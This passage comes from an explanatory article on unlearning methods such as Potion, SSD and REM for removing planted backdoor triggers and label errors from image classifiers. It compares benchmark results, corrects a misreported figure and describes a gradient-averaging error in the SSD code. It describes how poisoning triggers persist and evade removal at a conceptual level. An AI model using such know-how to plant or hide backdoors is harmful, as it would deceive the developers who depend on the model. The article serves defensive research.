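Differences between the two triggers could explain part of this. The sine wave's stripes cover the whole picture, while the other trigger is a few white pixels in a corner. A network also needs to detect stripes and edges to recognise fences, fabrics and zebras, so the weights that respond to the sine wave may matter for clean images too. That would lower their importance ratios and make them harder to pick out. The hidden samples also apparently taught the retrained network this trigger less reliably, since retraining scored 65.11%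 here, compared with 40.68% on the original benchmark.

The researchers also tested a trigger that appears in different places in different images. No method could remove this poison when given only one poisoned sample. A single image shows the trigger in only one position, so a method cannot learn from it that the same pattern has the same effect elsewhere.

Despite their modest scores, these tests are important for judging PTN because its settings, such as the 20% limit, come from observing how networks behave during unlearning rather than from a derivation. Such settings may work better on the networks where that behaviour was observed than on others. On a different architecture and a much larger dataset, Potion still removed most of the poison in the tests with the pixel and sine-wave triggers, but a developer should not expect 94%.

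### How much each part contributes

Schoepf and colleagues report that XLF and PTN each improve on the previous best method without the other. To separate the two effects, they also tested PTN with the original SSD importances. According to the text, this combination caused 46.13% of the damage SSD caused with its usual tuning, which would be about 2.6 points of accuracy.

The paper's results table does not support that number. In the table, 46.13% matches the row for loss-free SSD, while the row for SSD with PTN works out to about 66% of SSD's damage, or roughly 3.7 points. The 46.13% figure seems to have been copied from the wrong row.

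The correction reduces PTN's share of the improvement. Potion reduces the damage by 4.27 points in total, from 5.68 to 1.41. PTN alone would achieve about 3.1 of those points according to the figure in the text, but it achieves about 1.9 according to the table. The remaining 2.3 come from replacing SSD's importances with XLF. Better settings alone would therefore still leave a loss of nearly four points. This fits the suspicion that SSD often selects the wrong weights, since no choice of alpha can fully correct a bad ranking.

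Part of the improvement from 3.7 to 1.41 points comes from dropping the loss and part from dropping the square. Loss-free SSD scores about 2.6 points. Removing the square is a tiny change to the code, but it appears to have reduced the damage noticeably.

### Limits and the risk of false security

Schoepf and colleagues acknowledge that success on the found poison is only a rough guide to success on the rest. A detector may find only the most obvious cases, such as images where the trigger stands out against a dark background, and PTN would then stop once those cases were repaired. Potion also relies on poison making up only a small part of the training data.

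The paper covers only planted poison and leaves out the swapped labels, the other half of the benchmark by Goel and colleagues. This suits the method, because mislabelled cats and dogs share no trigger. A search that kept shrinking weights until the network stopped predicting the wrong labels could easily destroy its ability to tell cats from dogs. Schoepf and colleagues returned to such cases in 2025 with *REM*, which compares unlearning methods across different kinds of corrupted data.

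The three warn in their impact statement that methods like Potion could create a false sense of security. A developer might relax other defences, believing they can remove any poison later. Potion can only act on a trigger that somebody has already noticed. If an attacker has planted two triggers and the developer has found samples of only one, PTN will stop once that one is gone, and the second backdoor may still work.

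## Later tests of dampening on corrupted data, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Schoepf and colleagues returned in *REM* to the kinds of corruption that the Potion paper had left out. Brintrup was again a co-author, but Foster was not. The other five co-authors worked at Google, where Schoepf had been an intern. The team revised *REM* in February 2026. They tested Potion on random label errors and swapped classes as well as on planted triggers. Potion still removed the triggers, but it often ruined the network when used on the other corruptions.

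### Discovery rate and regularity

Goel and colleagues had shown that unlearning depends heavily on the discovery rate, the share of the corrupted data that the developer has found. However, the discovery rate cannot explain why Potion works against a trigger when the developer has found a tenth of the poison, yet fails on label errors even when all of them have been found. Schoepf and colleagues therefore add a second dimension, regularity, or how much the corrupted samples have in common. Poisoned images that share a trigger and a label have high regularity, random mislabelling has low regularity, and swapping labels between two classes falls in between.

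To measure regularity, they propose adapting the consistency score, which Jiang, Mozer and two others devised in 2020. Take a corrupted sample with input $x$ and wrong label $y$, and leave it out. Train networks on random sets $S$ of the other corrupted samples, and see how often they still predict $y$:

$$C(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{|S|=n}\left[P\big(f_S(x)=y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_S$ is a network trained on $S$, and the outer average is over different sizes $n$ of $S$. If the sample is a ship with the trigger, training on the other poisoned images makes the network predict class zero, so the score is high. If it is a frog mislabelled "truck", the other errors don't help the network predict that label, so it will predict "truck" only by chance.

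The regularity of the corruption also changes how a low discovery rate affects retraining. A few undiscovered samples with a trigger can restore the whole backdoor when a developer retrains, whereas 100 undiscovered random errors lead the network to memorise 100 wrong labels and do little further damage. As the discovery rate falls, the results of retraining therefore worsen gradually with random errors but suddenly with triggers.

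### Why unrelated errors defeat Potion

Potion relies on the corruption occupying a small group of weights. Schoepf and colleagues argue that this is likely for a trigger but unlikely for errors with nothing in common, because nothing would cause the network to store them in the same place.

An invented example shows what this does to the importance ratio. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 training images are bad, the developer has found them all, and a weight has an importance of 1 for every ordinary image. If the weight also carries a trigger, its importance might be 101 for each poisoned image. Its average importance is then 101 over the forget set and 3 over the full data, for a ratio of 34. If the weight instead helps to memorise a single wrong label, its importance is 101 for that image and 1 for all the others. The averages are 1.1 and 1.002, so the ratio is only 1.1, which makes the weight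 hard to distinguish from weights unrelated to the errors.

Because of this poor ranking, Potion's search can severely damage the network. With random errors, the network may keep giving the recorded labels until it has lost most of what it had learned. When cat and dog labels are swapped, a network that can no longer tell the two apart still gives the swapped label about half the time, so the search has to continue past that point.

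### How Potion scored

The main test used CIFAR10 and a ResNet-9 with half its usual capacity. Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 training images, or 2% of the data, by changing labels at random, swapping labels between two classes, or adding the trigger from the benchmark by Goel and colleagues. They tested each corruption at ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, with three random seeds.

They measured healing as the percentage of corrupted training images that the network labelled correctly afterwards, and utility as its accuracy on clean test images. They multiplied the two so that a method could not score well by damaging the network or leaving it unchanged. The table gives averages over all three corruptions and all ten discovery rates. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the forget set wrong.

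| Method | Healed | Clean accuracy | Healed × utility | Healed × utility, full-size network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 | 13.78 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 | 37.13 |
| Retraining | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 | 40.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 | 55.50 | 44.20 |
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 | 59.65 |

Potion lost almost 37 points of clean accuracy on average, compared with 1.41 in the 2024 tests, which used only triggers. But the newer average gives equal weight to two kinds of corruption that Potion was not built for. Schoepf and colleagues write that Potion excels on triggers, and the averages are consistent with a method that either works or fails badly. The product of Potion's average healing and average clean accuracy is only 26, while the average of the individual products is 36, so the runs that healed well must have been largely the same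 ones that kept their accuracy.

By a rough calculation, if Potion scored about 80 on triggers and 36.16 overall, it averaged about 14 on the two kinds of label error. The untreated network would have averaged over 40 on those errors, because it kept its full clean accuracy and almost all of its failures to heal were on triggers or memorised labels. For label errors, then, leaving the network untreated would have been better than applying Potion.

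The size of the failure depends on the setup. On the full-size network, Potion came within about 3 points of retraining. On Imagenette, a small ten-class version of ImageNet, with only 100 corrupted images, it lost about 7 points of clean accuracy and scored 42.61, while retraining scored 51.49.

The most surprising exception, in an appendix, involves example-tied dropout (ETD), a 2023 training method that gives each training sample some neurons of its own for memorisation and discards them after training. On networks trained this way, Potion scored 51.30 in the main test. When Schoepf and colleagues reduced each sample's share of these neurons from 20% to 5%, apparently also with ETD training, Potion scored 67.68, second to REM at 76.38. Potion's clean accuracy was 85.84%. They report that the results "do not vary greatly" with this setting, but Potion's score did.

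They also tried a Vision Transformer on photographs of house numbers, but Potion ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics processor. They blame Potion's importance calculations, but Potion had run on a Vision Transformer in 2024, and this one had only about 10 million weights in its main layers. The batch size of 2,048 images may have contributed, so the crash does not show that Potion cannot handle this kind of network.

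### How REM avoids the problem

Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) accepts that the remaining data contains undiscovered errors. It lets the network relearn them, but tries to steer them into neurons that the developer will throw away. It has four steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network. In the ResNet-9, these are extra channels in each convolutional layer.
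2. **Remove.** Train the original part of the network away from the recorded labels on the forget set. REM does this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method from research on language models. This step uses no other data, so it cannot bring back undiscovered errors, but it lowers accuracy.
3. **Repair and redirect.** Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the known bad samples with their wrong labels. Every sample passes through the whole original part and through a fixed subset of the new neurons. Ordinary samples get random subsets, while the known bad samples all share one. Meanwhile, NPO keeps pushing the wrong labels out of the original part, so the shared subset becomes the easiest place to learn them.
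4. **Drop.** Delete the new neurons.

ETD, which inspired the use of disposable neurons, handles random errors well on its own but fails on triggers, because a pattern that appears in many samples ends up in the neurons that all samples share. Assigning all the known bad samples to a single subset of neurons lets the network store the pattern there instead. In a run with half of the poison found, the original part of the network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images at first and to about 10% after five epochs, which is chance level with ten classes.

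REM keeps Potion's stopping rule, which ends the removal step when accuracy on the forget set's recorded labels falls below 20%. It uses this rule because the Potion experiments had shown that forgetting tends to happen suddenly. Schoepf and colleagues considered using Potion itself for this step but rejected it because the damage it did on less regular corruptions could not be repaired.

They call the redirection essential, but their comparison suggests that fine-tuning on the remaining data raises the score more. NPO alone scored 56.40. Following it with fine-tuning, without redirection, raised the score to 69.82, and redirection added another 3.6 points. REM took 10.7% of the original training time, and Potion took 9.1%.

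REM is weakest on undiscovered samples, because it assigns them random subsets of the new neurons. Each subset covers 20% of these neurons, so only about a fifth of an undiscovered sample's subset will overlap with the one reserved for known errors. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that softer assignments could increase the overlap.

### ASSD's claim about random errors

The *REM* results conflict with ASSD's delivery test, in which dampening seemed to help with random label errors at rates up to 5%. The conflict is indirect, since Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion rather than ASSD in *REM*, but it is still real because both methods select weights by the same kind of ratio.

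Potion shrinks weights until the wrong labels disappear, whereas ASSD shrinks a fixed share of the weights and stops. With 1,000 known errors in 50,000 images, that share would be about 1.1% (using natural logarithms). ASSD is therefore less likely to destroy the network, but it includes no check that the errors are gone.

Potion's stopping rule had also changed. In 2024 it stopped when the share of found samples with the attacker's label fell below 20% of its starting value, while in *REM* the limit was a flat 20%. For a network that had memorised 70% of the wrong labels, the old limit would have been 14%. The new rule therefore stopped earlier and cannot explain the extra damage. The different data and networks might explain some of it, since ASSD used order records and small, fully connected networks, while Potion used photographs.

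The two papers also measured success differently. The delivery test mainly measured accuracy on new orders. In *REM*, accuracy on new images was almost unrelated to whether the network still repeated random wrong labels on its training images. Even REM raised clean accuracy by only 0.60 points over the untreated network in the main test. ASSD's gains of up to 0.92 points are about as large as one could expect from removing errors, but they are weak evidence that the errors are gone.

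The underlying ideas are easier to reconcile. ASSD is based on the assumption that a network memorises rare cases in a few specialised weights, which could be true of each individual error. But a thousand unrelated errors could then occupy a thousand different groups of weights, which together would be large and hard to find.

Mozafari and colleagues compared their own method, which subtracts an estimated effect of the corruption from the weights, with subtracting a random change of the same size in each layer. The same control could have shown whether ASSD's gains in the delivery test came from targeting the errors.

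### Tests by other groups

Mozafari and colleagues also chose Potion as their baseline for triggers because it was the leading method that does not need the retain set. They poisoned 2%, 10% or 20% of the data, compared with at most 2% in the benchmark that Potion was developed on. Larger amounts are harder for any dampening method because they lower the importance ratios. With 20% poisoned, a weight that serves only the trigger has a ratio of about 5, so dampening with lambda at 1 would leave it with about a fifth of its value.

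Most other groups have tested the original SSD, so their results apply to Potion and ASSD only as far as the three methods share weaknesses. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* repeats the trigger and label-swap tests by Goel and colleagues, again at ten discovery rates. The Toronto researchers compared SSD with their own method, RELOAD, which resets the weights it links most closely to the forget set, then trains on the remaining data.

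On CIFAR10, SSD lowered clean accuracy by an average of 3.05 points with 100 poisoned images, 14.03 with 500 and 0.66 with 1,000. With 500 images, the standard deviation across discovery rates was almost 23 points, so the loss was small at some rates and very large at others. On CIFAR100 with 500 poisoned images, the average change was exactly zero, with no variation, probably because the chosen settings left the network unchanged.

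RELOAD corrected more of the damaged predictions than the other methods in most tests with low discovery rates, but it too reduced clean accuracy. In the tests with triggers, the loss was about 8 points on CIFAR10 and 13 on CIFAR100.

The Toronto researchers also tried correcting the known bad samples and returning them to the training data. With 1,000 poisoned images, SSD then reduced accuracy on CIFAR100 from 74.34% to 1%, the level of random guessing. RELOAD reduced it to about 1% at all three amounts of poison.

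Another of their tests is relevant to regularity, although it used correct data. When SSD had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR100, accuracy on the remaining training data fell to 1.01%. Random samples have little in common, so the drop fits the explanation in *REM*. But the forget set was also much larger than the 100 random images that SSD had removed without harm in 2023, and poorly chosen settings could have caused the collapse.

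In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, including SSD, in six scenarios. In one scenario the developer knows all the poisoned samples, but the methods' success there still depended heavily on the type of attack. This supports the view that the discovery rate alone does not determine how hard a problem is. Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, so a method could also fail for lack of tuning. Pawelczyk and colleagues were more negative in the title of their 2025 paper, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*.

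### Training seeds and an error in the SSD code

Some of the variation in SSD's results comes from the network it is applied to. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained the same ResNet-18 design 75 times, changing only the random seed, and ran SSD ten times on each network. The task was to forget whole classes of CIFAR images, not corrupted data. The standard deviation between networks in accuracy on the remaining classes was about 11 points for SSD and about 3 points for loss-free SSD.

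The 2023 paper used a single trained network for each task, so SSD's 32-point loss on the class "baby" may have been partly due to chance variation between networks. *REM* used three seeds, which is too few to establish small differences if Potion varies as much as SSD. But a 37-point average loss over 90 runs is too large to be due to such variation.

Lanyon and colleagues also found an error in the published SSD code. SSD should square each sample's gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with a weight) before averaging, but the code averages the gradients within each batch before squaring. If two samples in a batch have gradients of 3 and −3, the correct importance is 9, but the code computes zero. The computed importance also depends on how the samples are batched, so SSD can give different results on the same network.

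This error probably affects regular and irregular corruption differently. Poisoned images with the same trigger tend to push a weight in the same direction, so their gradients don't cancel much when averaged. Gradients from unrelated samples partly cancel, which lowers that weight's importance for the full data. The code may therefore make triggers stand out more than the formula would. Because of the error, the code's importance ratios may also exceed the formula's ceiling, which is 10 for a forget set of 10%.

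With alpha still at 10, correcting the error raised the standard deviation of SSD's accuracy on the forgotten class from about 0.3 to 21 points, so the corrected version would need new settings. Loss-free SSD improved on the remaining classes, where the standard deviation fell from about 3 points to 0.25. Lanyon and colleagues did not test ASSD or Potion, which would have the same error if their code averages gradients within batches.

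### Finding more of the poison

All the tests of corrupted data start from a given set of known bad samples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to enlarge that set before unlearning, by tracing a model's wrong answer on a poisoned input back to the training samples responsible. This would help most when the developer retrains to remove a trigger.
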